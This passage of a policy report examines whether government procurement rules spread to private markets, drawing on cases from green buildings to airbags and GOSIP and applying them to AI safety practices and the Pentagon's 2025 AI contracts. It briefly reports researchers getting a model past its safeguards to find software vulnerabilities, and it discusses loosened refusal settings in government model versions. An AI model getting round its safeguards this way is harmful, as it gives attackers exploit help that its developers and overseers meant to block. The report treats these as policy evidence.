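The most careful evidence comes from construction. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied whether private developers in California built greener after their city adopted a green building rule that applied only to the city's own buildings. Most of these rules required new public buildings to meet LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), a rating scheme that the non-profit US Green Building Council started in 1998. A building earns points for features ranging from bike racks to the clean-up of polluted land.

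Cities that adopt green rules tend to be larger, richer and better educated than others, and their residents care more about the environment, so comparing them directly with other cities would be misleading. The study therefore used data on 735 cities between 2001 and 2008 and matched adopting cities with others that had a similar population and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among registered cars. This left 26 adopting cities and 180 comparison cities. The study excluded the four largest cities, which had no suitable match, and seven that had also imposed green rules on private builders. It also matched 80 cities that bordered an adopter but had no such rule with 291 others.

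The outcomes were the number of private buildings that developers registered for LEED and the number of local architects, engineers and other professionals who passed the Council's exam. For each year that a rule had been in force, the authors estimated these increases:

| Outcome | Cities with a rule | Neighbouring cities without one |
|---|---|---|
| Private LEED registrations | 2.1 (about 30% of the average total) | 0.15 (12%) |
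| Accredited professionals | 9.2 (22%) | 0.7 (10%) |

The percentages compare one year's effect with the average total over all eight years, so a rule in force for three years was associated with roughly six extra private buildings. Planning officials in the neighbouring cities had not committed themselves to green building, so favours from a sympathetic permit office are unlikely to explain the increase there.

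The results are weaker when the authors compare each city with its own past. The effect on private registrations in adopting cities is still positive but no longer statistically significant, though it remains significant in neighbouring cities. Professionals in the neighbouring cities were also qualifying faster than those in the comparison cities before any rule took effect. The authors suggest that public debate before adoption may explain this, but those regions may have been moving towards green building anyway. NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* (2013), a summary of an earlier version of the study, reported that LEED spread nearly twice as fast in adopting cities, and that figure alone probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

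### Why the green rules spread

Simcoe and Toffel tested three explanations. One was that the rules made developers and tenants aware of LEED or gave it legitimacy. If so, the effect should have been larger in cities with more hidden demand for green buildings, which they measured by Prius ownership, education and votes on environmental ballot measures. They found no such pattern.

The effect was, if anything, somewhat larger in big cities. If public demand had instead worked by letting existing suppliers operate at a larger scale and lower their prices, the effect should have been largest in small cities, where suppliers are few and competition is weak.

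The paper favours the remaining explanation, a deadlock in which developers hesitate to build green until they can hire people who know how, and architects and contractors hesitate to train until they see clients. A city that commits to green public buildings guarantees some work, so architects and contractors train, and private developers can then hire them.

A deadlock of this kind requires that more professionals lead to more green buildings and that more green buildings lead to more professionals. Simple correlations can't separate the two effects, so the study used instrumental variables, each of which changes the supposed cause but affects the outcome in no other way. To isolate the effect of professionals, it used green rules in cities 25 to 50 miles away. Those rules are unlikely to change a local developer's tastes, but architects will travel that far for work. When the number of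 accredited professionals within 25 miles was about 2.7 times as high, a city had 0.56 more private registrations, almost double what the plain correlation implied. For the opposite direction, the study used the amount of new construction in a city and estimated that each private registration produced about three more accredited professionals. By the paper's own account, these two links are necessary for a deadlock but do not prove that one existed.

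In the decision model, the cities reduced C for private developers by creating a supply of trained people whom anyone could hire.

Simcoe and Toffel warn against extrapolating their result to markets where the government's share is small, adopters gain little directly and standards are mature. In their case, government paid for 26% of American spending on maintenance and repair construction, owners of LEED buildings could charge rents 3–5% higher, and LEED was only just becoming the dominant standard. The government's share of the frontier AI market is plainly small, but frontier AI is closer to the LEED case on maturity of standards, because no test for dangerous capabilities has become standard.

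The study also explains how a purchasing rule can backfire. Suppliers that would have done more may settle just above the required level, and private buyers may decide that the government is already doing enough. The study did not measure whether the new LEED buildings saved energy. A certificate for AI models could also spread without making the models any safer.

### Government cars and ethanol pumps

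Drivers will not buy cars that need an unusual fuel until stations sell it, and stations will not sell it until enough drivers have such cars. US federal and state rules tried to break this deadlock by making many government fleets buy flex-fuel cars, which run on petrol or on E85, a blend of 85% ethanol and 15% petrol. *Building out alternative fuel retail infrastructure* (Corts, 2010) studied the effect in six Midwestern states that had over 60% of the country's E85 stations. It found that government purchases of these cars led private stations to add E85. The finding held when the paper used instrumental variables to allow for fleet managers who chose flex-fuel cars because ethanol was already on sale nearby.

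Resources' *Flex Fuel Vehicles and Alternative Fuel Infrastructure*, Corts's summary for general readers, estimates the effect at one more station for every 100 to 170 government flex-fuel cars in a county. The policy was also meant to persuade private drivers to buy flex-fuel cars once the fuel was easy to find, but Corts writes that his data reveal little about whether they did. He has therefore shown only that public buying drew in private suppliers.

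The purchases also did little to reduce the government's own petrol use. Agencies followed the purchasing rule, but Auto Rental News reported that more than 92% of the fuel used by the federal alternative-fuel fleet was still ordinary petrol, because agencies had sent many of the cars to places hundreds of miles from a suitable pump.

Corts's estimate suggests that even a small buyer can have an effect. An order for 150 cars matters little to a carmaker, but it can determine whether a station owner installs a pump. Shriver, who modelled the same market, estimated that the first station in an area needs about 300 compatible vehicles nearby to make a profit. The government's share of the whole market may therefore matter less than the size of its order relative to the size of the supplier it is trying to attract.

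Corts also notes that the effect disappears for natural gas buses that refuel at their own depots, as they often do, because other drivers can't use those depots. Similarly, other buyers can't use an evaluation that CAISI runs for an agency and keeps confidential.

Public buying can reduce private buying. Marron (1997) showed in *Buying Green* that if each extra unit costs more to produce than the last, government purchases raise the price and private customers buy less. If production has large economies of scale, private customers may buy more. Simcoe and Toffel looked for clear examples of green public purchasing displacing private purchases and found none. A finished AI evaluation has large economies of scale, but few people can run a realistic test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. A sudden federal requirement could draw them away from voluntary testing for other developers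 until more people were trained.

*The Role of Government Contracting in Corporate Environmental Policies* (Huang, 2025) finds that companies that sell to government do more to cut emissions at source when agencies increase their preference for green suppliers. Evidence from a reform of EU purchasing rules supports the view that the preference causes the cuts. Cutting emissions changes how a company operates, so it resembles a developer-level requirement such as weight security more closely than a green building does. The effect was stronger at companies that depended more on outside financing, as Anthropic does. But suppliers may cut emissions just to win more government contracts, so the finding provides little evidence about private demand.

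None of these studies clearly finds that there was no spillover, which is a reason for some scepticism. Researchers and journals tend to prefer positive results, and people rarely collect data on a rule that nobody outside government noticed. Requirements that failed to spread are easier to find in the history of technology than in economics journals.

### The airbag purchase

In October 1981 Raymond Peck, who ran the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), cancelled a rule that would have required carmakers to protect occupants automatically, with airbags or seat belts that fastened themselves. Airbag makers were already short of orders. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) gives a detailed history of what Peck did next. Albaum had been an executive at an insurer that campaigned for airbags, and he acknowledges that he is not neutral.

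Peck asked the large American carmakers to offer airbags voluntarily. General Motors and Chrysler showed little interest. Ford still had a mothballed pilot plant, and its safety staff worked out a plan with Peck for GSA to invite bids for 5,000 compact cars with driver-side airbags. When the government announced the plan in April 1983, it did not mention that a supplier was already waiting. Ford was the only bidder and agreed to supply the cars, all Tempos, for the 1985 model year.

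NHTSA paid about $1,050 extra for each car, or about $5.3 million in all, according to GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984). GAO noted that the fleet was too small to prove statistically that airbags saved lives, but that it could still provide information on carmakers' capacity to produce airbags, the bags' reliability and whether drivers would accept them. The Defense Department bought 300 of the 1985 cars, and GSA bought 1,500 more Tempos for 1987. Roberts (1989), in *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles*, counted 167 crashes in which an airbag inflated, in these cars and in police cars that NHTSA had fitted with airbags. None caused a severe injury, and he knew of no airbag that had failed to inflate when it should have.

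Private demand was slower to appear. Ford had hoped that orders from private fleets would bring production to 35,000 cars. Several insurers, including Allstate and State Farm, bought Tempos for their own staff. But when Ford offered the airbag to the public as an option costing more than $800, hardly anyone took it. By February 1987 Ford had sold 455 Tempos and 294 of the similar Mercury Topaz with airbags. Albaum adds that dealers seemed to dislike the cars, which customers had to order specially.

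A new federal rule then changed the market. In July 1984, three months after Ford announced its deal with GSA, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole ordered carmakers to put automatic protection in 10% of new cars from September 1986, 25% from September 1987, 40% from September 1988, and all from September 1989. Carmakers could comply with automatic belts, and most planned to, but the rule gave extra credit for airbags. By mid-1988, Chrysler had made driver-side airbags standard on six car lines, according to Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988).

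About 27% of new cars had driver airbags in the 1990 model year, and almost all had them by 1995. Congress required them in a 1991 law, but by then customers were already choosing them over automatic belts. A Ford executive attributed this preference to news stories about drivers who had survived bad crashes.

The federal purchase could have contributed to this, but the rule came so soon afterward that nobody can separate their effects. Mercedes-Benz's sales are evidence against giving the purchase much credit. The company had no part in the GSA deal, yet it was expected to account for about 85,000 of the 100,000 airbag cars sold in the United States in 1986. European carmakers later adopted airbags without any regulation. Albaum claims only that the federal contracts helped what was left of the airbag industry survive until demand arrived, and the evidence fits that claim. The Tempos gave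 Ford production experience and the government a safety record, at trivial cost to both.

### Section 508 and commercial software

Tillipman's precedent for a purchasing rule that spread is Section 508, the accessibility requirement for federal technology purchases. Her evidence is that other customers asked for the same compliance documents. This shows that the paperwork spread, but not that federal purchasing made commercial software easier for blind people to use, which is much harder to establish.

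California's cities adopted green rules at different times, and many never did, which gave Simcoe and Toffel a comparison group. Section 508 left no similar comparison group because it applied to all federal agencies, and so to every vendor selling to them. The same companies also faced other pressures in those years. People with disabilities sued businesses over inaccessible websites, and the World Wide Web Consortium, a private standards body, published accessibility guidelines that many companies followed. In 2017 the federal government rewrote the Section 508 standards around those guidelines.

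The decision model still gives some reason to believe Tillipman. Once a company has made its menus work with a screen reader, which reads text aloud, maintaining a second version without that feature would cost money. Selling a single product is then cheaper even if there is very little private demand for the feature. Section 508 probably improved some commercial software for this reason, but the effect could be large or small.

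### Three mandates that private buyers ignored

In the 1980s the US government tried to choose the technical rules by which computers exchange data. International committees were developing a set called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), but the Pentagon and many researchers already used TCP/IP, the set on which today's internet runs. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, led the work on GOSIP, a purchasing specification for OSI. History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action* recounts that representatives of 19 government organisations took part, and that the Pentagon, with the most to lose from a change, was a major contributor. According to *GOSIP Overview*, a 1991 guide, GOSIP became enforceable in August 1990 and was binding for new networking products and services across the federal government.

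Agencies kept buying TCP/IP because it worked and few OSI products were ready for sale. Even the Corporation for Open Systems, a non-profit set up to test OSI products, chose TCP/IP for its internal network in 1987 because its computer supplier did not yet support OSI.

Agencies could also comply with the rule without using the technology it required them to buy. According to a history quoted in *GOSIP & compliance* (Purvy, 2022), network administrators kept running TCP/IP because the mandate covered only what agencies bought, not what they used. Observers told Tech Monitor that most of the OSI technology bought under the rule was "left in its wrapping". In September 1994, after an expert panel had concluded that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs, NIST proposed dropping the requirement in a notice circulated by Medin (1994) in *Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and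 179*.

Internet Hall of Fame (2015) attributes OSI's failure to slow committee work and standards that were never fully implemented. It adds that the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supported the internet throughout the 1980s. The government was therefore requiring agencies to buy OSI technology while funding the development of its rival.

The Pentagon had more success with Ada, a programming language it developed and then required for its own software. According to Nextgov's *It's Ada vs. the commercial world* (1996), Ada was unchallenged in weapons and aircraft electronics because engineers considered it the most reliable language for that work. It appealed much less to commercial programmers. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) found that the requirement had helped with custom military software but had often been counterproductive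 where commercial languages had strong support, because it cut the Pentagon off from the tools everyone else was building. In *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (April 1997), the Department of Defense ordered an end to the requirement.

The programming language Ada lasted where engineers shared the Pentagon's worry that a software error could kill people. A bank writing payroll software had no such worry. If the comparison holds for AI, testing requirements would spread most easily to hospitals, power companies and others for whom a failure would be very damaging, and least easily to companies that want a cheap writing assistant.

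Buyers disliked the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys, an arrangement known as key escrow. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists purchasing among the ways the government could influence encryption. The FBI bought about 9,000 telephone devices with the chip to try to start a market, but manufacturers built very little else with it. Customers who cared enough to encrypt their calls did not want the government to hold a key, so B was well below zero. The Council's report urged the government to stop promoting key escrow, according to Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996).

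### Conditions for spread, applied to AI

The cases are too few and too different to yield a law, but five conditions separate the ones that spread from the ones that didn't. The three AI safety practices meet them to different degrees:

| Condition | Dangerous-capability tests | Incident reporting | Weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private buyers gain from the practice | Weakly | Partly | Weakly, though developers gain |
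| Purchases pay for something scarce that others can use | Yes, if outside testers do the work | Yes, if others can read the reports | Partly |
| A workable version exists, with no entrenched rival | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| The rule covers conduct as well as purchase | Only if results count | Depends on the wording | Yes, if it covers every copy |
| The government sticks with the rule | Doubtful | Likelier, because of state law | Doubtful |

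Owners of LEED buildings collected higher rents, and people who bought airbags were less likely to die in a crash, but the benefits of a dangerous-capability test go mostly to people other than the buyer. A hospital gains little when its chatbot's developer learns that the model could help someone build a weapon. It would gain more if it could use the result to reassure patients, regulators or insurers, as LEED owners can with a lobby plaque and a listing in a public database. Buyers can't use CAISI's reviews this way if officials have told it to stop publishing them. Insurers could create some of the missing demand for testing. In 1986, before there was good statistical evidence that airbags worked, Nationwide cut its premiums for occupant injuries by 25% for cars with driver airbags.

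Customers want to know about failures in products they use, so there is some private demand for incident reporting. But they could come to oppose it if reports to the government contained their conversations, which would be uncomfortably like the access to private communications that the Clipper chip was designed to give it. Securing model weights mainly benefits the developer and the public, so few buyers would pay more for it.

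A government with a small share of the market has the best chance of influencing private buyers and sellers when its purchases support something scarce that others can also use. The federal airbag order added about $5.3 million in costs, and the ethanol effect took 100 to 170 cars. These amounts were small for a carmaker but large for a dormant production line or a filling station. In AI, the nearest equivalent is the people who can test a model for dangerous capabilities. If agencies required tests by accredited outside assessors, as Tillipman recommends, they would create steady work for a new profession, and private buyers and smaller developers could then hire the same people. Requiring CAISI's own staff to do all the testing would do much less to create a workforce that others could hire.

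Incident reports would help other developers and customers if they went into a database those groups could read, but not if they stayed with one contracting officer. Federal demand for model weight security might encourage companies to sell improved secure hardware, but most of the cost is the developer's work on its own systems, which no government purchase can make available to others.

Public purchasing requirements have spread to private markets when a workable version already existed and no rival was entrenched. Ford had a pilot plant ready when Peck called, while GOSIP depended on products that vendors had yet to build. Dangerous-capability testing falls between these cases, because developers and CAISI already run the tests but the methods are not settled. An agency that wrote today's methods into a long contract could repeat the GOSIP mistake, so it would do better to require testing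 by a competent assessor and let the methods change. Incident reporting is simple enough to require now. Ordinary computer security is well understood, but protection against a determined foreign government is much harder, and if a contract required it immediately, there might be no bidder able to comply.

Purchasing rules can fail when they cover what is bought but not what happens afterwards. Agencies bought OSI products and left them in their boxes, and they filled flex-fuel cars with petrol. The AI equivalent is a rule, such as OpenAI's, that requires an evaluation but attaches no consequence to the result. A reporting duty limited to the government's own use of a model would leave a similar gap. A weight-security clause that covers every copy of the model avoids the problem if someone checks compliance, but the suspension of CMMC's second phase has made outside checks less likely.

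**Persistence.** Airbags spread after a regulation with fixed dates replaced the one Peck had cancelled, and carmakers could not safely assume that the new one would disappear too. The federal government gave up on GOSIP about four years after enforcement began, and had supported its rival throughout. Federal policy on AI testing has changed course more than once since January 2025, so developers have good reason to doubt that a testing clause or an expensive security requirement would last. Incident reporting is more likely to last, because state frontier AI laws would still require it of large developers if the contract term lapsed. If the practice does become universal, those laws will make it hard to tell how much federal purchasing contributed, as Dole's rule did with airbags.

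## Government versions of AI models and what reaches the commercial products

In the decision model, a government's terms are less likely to reach other customers when a separate government product is cheap to build. All four companies that signed Pentagon agreements in 2025 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) now offer government products. The versions for civilian agencies differ from the commercial products mainly in hosting and settings, which are fairly cheap to change. Some national security customers get different models.

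### What each company sells to agencies

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025. Agencies ran it in their own accounts on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so they handled much of the security compliance themselves. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), the product used GPT-4o, then the company's flagship model, under the same usage policies as its other services. That June, OpenAI (2025) brought ChatGPT Gov into a wider programme, OpenAI for Government, which also offered a few customers custom models for national security.

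OpenAI now also runs a government service itself. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, the interface through which other software uses its models, had received FedRAMP authorisation at the Moderate level, the middle of three. This moved much of the security work from the agency to the developer. Commercial customers, such as a bank that buys from OpenAI, could benefit from that work only if the developer does it.

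The service is still a separate version. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* explains that the service offers all the flagship GPT models available on the commercial API. However, agencies must send API requests to a dedicated government address, and OpenAI adds access restrictions. Web search relies on stored pages, and the image, speech and life science models are missing.

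Google launched Gemini for Government in August 2025. *Introducing 'Gemini for Government'* (Dahut, 2025) describes a package of Google's commercial cloud and Gemini models, with security features authorised at FedRAMP's High level, for less than 50 cents per agency for a year. Dahut, who runs Google's public sector business, says agencies can also tune the models themselves. The announcement does not discuss refusals by the models.

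A month earlier, xAI (2025) had offered agencies its commercial Grok 4 model and tools, plus custom models for some national security and science customers. In December, xAI promised a family of "government-optimized" models for classified work (*Supporting the DOW's mission with AI*, 2025).

The Pentagon offers several of these products on its own platform, GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with a military version of Gemini. It added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government on 31 August 2026, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT...* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Staff can use both for sensitive unclassified information. Data from ChatGPT Mil stays inside the Pentagon's environment, and OpenAI does not train on it.

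Claude Gov differs more from its commercial counterpart. Anthropic introduced it in June 2025, in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), as a set of custom models available only to customers who work in classified environments. These can include Top Secret systems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). The models refuse less often when handling classified material and are better at reading intelligence documents, relevant foreign languages and cybersecurity data. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether it trained them from scratch or adapted its commercial models, which would have been far cheaper.

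Civilian agencies mostly use the same models as private companies, while some national security agencies use different ones. Tests by civilian agencies are therefore more likely to cover the models the public uses. The Pentagon has more bargaining power than most civilian agencies, but its classified purchases may be a poor way to improve the AI everyone else uses.

### Which government requirements have spread

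| Requirement | Level | Extra work for the government version | Spread to commercial products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting and access controls | Product | Yes | Not shown |
| Data handling | Product | Little | Business customers already had the main terms |
| Refusals and usage limits | Product | Yes, mostly to loosen them | Not shown |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Either | None announced | Anthropic promised more, after export controls |
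| Incident reports | Either | None announced | Anthropic promised more, after export controls |
| Weight security | Developer | None announced | Not shown |

**Hosting.** FedRAMP is a good place to look for spillover because the government wants it to happen there. Shalanda Young, then director of OMB, wrote the memorandum that governs the programme, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024). She told officials not to push cloud companies into making separate federal products, and expected the companies to build security improvements from FedRAMP into their core services, "benefiting all customers". She offered no evidence that they had done so. FedRAMP's *OMB Memorandum M-24-15* (2024) still presents her text as the basis of the programme.

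OpenAI's version doesn't fit that aim very well, because its extra access restrictions apply only to the government service. The company's engineers did a good deal of security work to get the authorisation, but OpenAI does not say whether any of it changed the standard product. It does say that it wants to narrow the gap between the two, by which it mainly means giving agencies the features that businesses already have. That would not improve the businesses' security.

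FedRAMP also did not ask about the models themselves when it began to fast-track chatbots for federal workers in August 2025. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first on the list. To qualify, a service had to offer business features such as single sign-on, keep customers' data separate, and either show demand from at least five large agencies or have a recommendation from the government's chief information officers. The criteria in FedRAMP (2025) include no test for dangerous capabilities, although OpenAI was already sharing its models with the government's testers and could probably have met such a requirement easily.

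**Data handling.** OpenAI's government service has the same retention policies as ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI does not train on customers' data from either. An agency that demands a ban on training is therefore asking for something OpenAI's business customers already have. These government terms seem to have come from the commercial market.

**Refusals and usage limits.** Government versions mostly loosen these safeguards. A commercial model may have good reason to refuse work on what looks like a leaked secret document, but the same refusal is a defect when the user is an analyst with a security clearance. Claude Gov's lower refusal rate therefore does not prove that it is less safe. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether the models also refuse less often on other subjects, such as weapons.

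Anthropic also changes its written rules for some agencies. It has described contractual exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its *Usage Policy* now allows such exceptions for certain government customers when the company judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. The general policy still applies to everyone else.

Google appears to have gone further in a classified agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own. Fortune (2026) quoted Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to stop the deal. He described the same commitment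 on safety filters and added that Google could not veto how the government used the model. Neither report says whether Google has changed any filters.

There is no sign that these looser terms have affected the ordinary versions of Claude or Gemini. Easy separation between government and public versions is useful because it lets a government weaken safeguards for itself without weakening them for the public. If Google could offer only one set of filters, it would have to refuse the Pentagon or change the product for everyone.

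**Dangerous-capability tests.** Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but its announcement gives no results. The other companies' launch announcements also give no safety results for their government versions. The companies may have reported their tests elsewhere or kept them secret, but the announcements do not show whether any government model is more dangerous than its commercial counterpart.

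The usual tests may also be too narrow for government work. Anthropic said in its March 2026 court complaint that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, the two uses it refused to allow. A government that wanted those uses would need additional tests, which would probably have little value outside government because few private customers would ask for them.

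The companies' launch announcements do not describe any special duty to report incidents involving the government versions, but contracts that the public cannot read could include one.

**Weight security.** Where the announcements discuss security, they describe protecting the agency's data, not the model. A Top Secret network protects only the copy of Claude that runs on it. Engineers might use what they learn from running a model on a classified network to protect the commercial one. The announcements don't mention this, and there is too little public information to tell whether it has happened.

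### A government demand that changed the commercial product

The clearest case of government pressure improving a safeguard for everyone came from export controls rather than a purchase. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the dispute that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

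Anthropic and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the report. The company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with the new classifier for all users.

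The improvement may have been small. Anthropic found that every other model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, so the block did little to keep that information from an attacker. The classifier also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic had an interest in arguing that the original problem was minor, but no reason to exaggerate the disruption to its own customers.

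Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify it quickly of significant misuse or ways around the safeguards. These promises build on nearly two years of work with the government's testers, so the dispute doesn't fully explain them. They apply to models that Anthropic sells to the public, and a buyer that got them into a contract would have achieved what supporters of purchasing conditions want.

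The export controls cut off Anthropic's private sales and also concerned the public's access to the model, so Anthropic could not solve the problem with a safer version for government users. A contract condition could work the same way if it required a safeguard in every version of the model, but the government's only leverage would be the value of its own business.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

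Government products usually start from a commercial model and change it for the agency. Anthropic does nearly the reverse with its Fable and Mythos models. The public gets Fable, the restricted version, while approved organisations can get Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic launched the first pair on 9 June 2026, built on the same underlying model and sold at the same price. When Fable's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

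The arrangement allows more than two versions. Anthropic gave cybersecurity partners Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, and planned to give some biologists a version that kept the cyber safeguards but dropped those on biology and chemistry. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the current model has a similar arrangement, and security teams can also apply for fuller cyber capabilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Because the classifiers are separate from the main model, Anthropic can change them for one group of customers without retraining the model.

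Building the safeguards was much harder than leaving them off. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams, and participants in an external bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break them. But once the classifiers existed, Anthropic could sell versions with and without them at the same price. This suggests that safeguards of this type cost little to separate from the model, though price is only a rough guide to cost.

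A government could pay for much of a new safeguard's development, and the developer might still switch it off for private customers, perhaps because safeguards annoy people. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, expecting this to frustrate users, and later changed the biology safeguards to reduce false alarms.

Testing is harder to separate by version than safeguards are. One system card, a developer's report of a model's test results, covers both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. For the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic measured misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5 and expected Fable 5 to behave similarly because both used the same underlying model. It tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around safeguards, on Fable 5.

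The 5.2 results show the same division. In cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic reports scores for Mythos because Fable's safeguards would interfere with the tests. On a scientific research benchmark that the safeguards affect less, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. An agency's test of the underlying model would therefore be useful to every customer, unlike a test of one version's safeguards.

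Anthropic has also had to make exceptions to a data-retention rule meant for all customers. At the June launch, it required that all traffic on its Mythos-class models be stored for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds, so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. Some customers can now use Fable 5.2 with no data retention while Anthropic prepares a system to monitor prompts and responses stored on the customer's own infrastructure. An agency that wanted a similar exception could cite this one as a precedent.

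The simplest form of separate hosting has a published price. Anthropic charges 10% more to run Fable 5.2 only in the United States, so a customer that would otherwise spend $10 million a year pays $11 million. Any customer can buy this option. A classified network is much more complex, and the four companies' announcements don't include its cost.

If the government pays a surcharge that covers the whole cost of a separate version, the developer's own cost of separation, S in the decision model, falls to zero. The developer then no longer saves money by extending a condition to all customers, and will do this only if private customers would pay enough to justify it.

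## The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI developers

Within a month in the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed other transaction agreements (OTs) with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A safeguard reaches every version of a model only if the buyer asks for that, and the Pentagon had an unusually good chance to ask because nearly every term of these agreements was open to negotiation.

### What the Pentagon agreed to buy

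The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the Department of Defense, made all four awards. It signed with OpenAI on 16 June and announced the other three on 14 July. The department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists each July award as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement" worth $200 million, and the department had described OpenAI's in the same words. Each company was to develop prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", a scope broad enough to include both combat and payroll. The third company in the July notice is AIQ Phase LLC, evidently an xAI entity.

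The CDAO wanted "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision, and wanted the developers to learn more about the military's needs (CDAO, 2025). Officials described the approach as "commercial-first".

The $200 million figure for each contract is a ceiling. The department obligated $1,999,998 to each company at signing, just under $8 million in all, or 1% of the combined ceiling. The rest depended on whether CDAO exercised its options (Breaking Defense, 2025). NBC News reported a minimum of $2 million per company, with anything above that depending on how the partnership went.

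According to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, the potential value of OpenAI's agreement had risen by only one dollar by the end of March 2026, and its end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The entries for the other three agreements, which date from August 2025, list two-year terms, although the official notices estimated completion by July 2026. The Pentagon also gets AI models by other means, such as an Army platform for language models and the Maven Smart System, so the four agreements don't account for all its spending on them.

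Each company had received $2 million of a possible $200 million and had to satisfy CDAO to get more, which in principle put the Pentagon in a strong position as a buyer. Officials could have made the next payment depend on a dangerous-capability test, or on proof that the developer had secured its model weights. But $2 million would not pay for serious security work, so a developer's willingness to accept an expensive condition would have depended on whether it expected to receive the other $198 million.

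### The safety terms that are public

Neither the official notices nor CDAO's announcement mentions a duty to test models for dangerous capabilities, report incidents, protect weights or publish a safety framework. The closest CDAO came was to describe frontier AI companies as pioneers in addressing the technology's benefits and risks.

An announcement leaves out most of a contract, so this proves little. Much more became public in September 2026, after The Intercept sued for the documents with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The lawsuit produced more than 400 pages covering all four agreements and later amendments, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). The companies agreed to build tools that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

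Two kinds of provision in those pages could affect safety. All four agreements commit the company and the department to share information, which might include reports of incidents. The documents also mention risk forecasting and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. The forecasting and exercises probably concern how adversaries might use AI, and a company could take part without testing its own model for the risks discussed.

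The limits that were public in 2025 mostly applied to the buyer. When OpenAI announced the pilot, it said every use had to be consistent with its usage policies. Anthropic later told a court that its usage policy had always ruled out certain uses of Claude. The department had agreed, at least at first, to work within both vendors' policies.

The Pentagon has its own testing rules. Its directive on autonomous weapons, for example, requires realistic tests before the military fields such a weapon. But these rules cover the systems the department deploys and place no duty on the rest of the developer's business. Testing whether a targeting tool confuses a bus with a tank does not show whether the underlying model would help a member of the public make a pathogen.

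Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that testing and risk assessment typically take much longer than the four awards' timescales. In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she also said that the Pentagon had recently halved the office that oversees operational testing. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* adds that industry leaders have gained influence over the testing and oversight of products in which they have a financial stake.

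### Why so much is still secret

Part of the secrecy comes from the type of contract. When an agency buys under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, an outsider who knows which clauses apply can look up their standard text, but knowing that an agreement is an OT tells an outsider very little about what either side must do. The law on OTs also lets the department withhold, for five years, proposals and technical information that a company submitted in confidence, which could easily include a developer's unpublished test results.

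The rest of the secrecy is habit. The Intercept had to sue for the pages it obtained, and many of them are heavily redacted. As late as July 2026, Warren (2026) complained to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the department had announced another set of AI agreements with virtually no contract details. Some information about ordinary contracts is also kept from the public. Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a legal analysis of how the Pentagon buys AI, notes that the government's evaluations of contractors' performance are exempt from freedom of information requests.

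One of the redactions could therefore hide a safety condition. Private customers could not ask for the same condition because they could not read it, but a secret duty to secure every copy of a model would still protect everyone. The only available way to check for such a condition is to examine the developers' public conduct after the awards.

### The award to xAI

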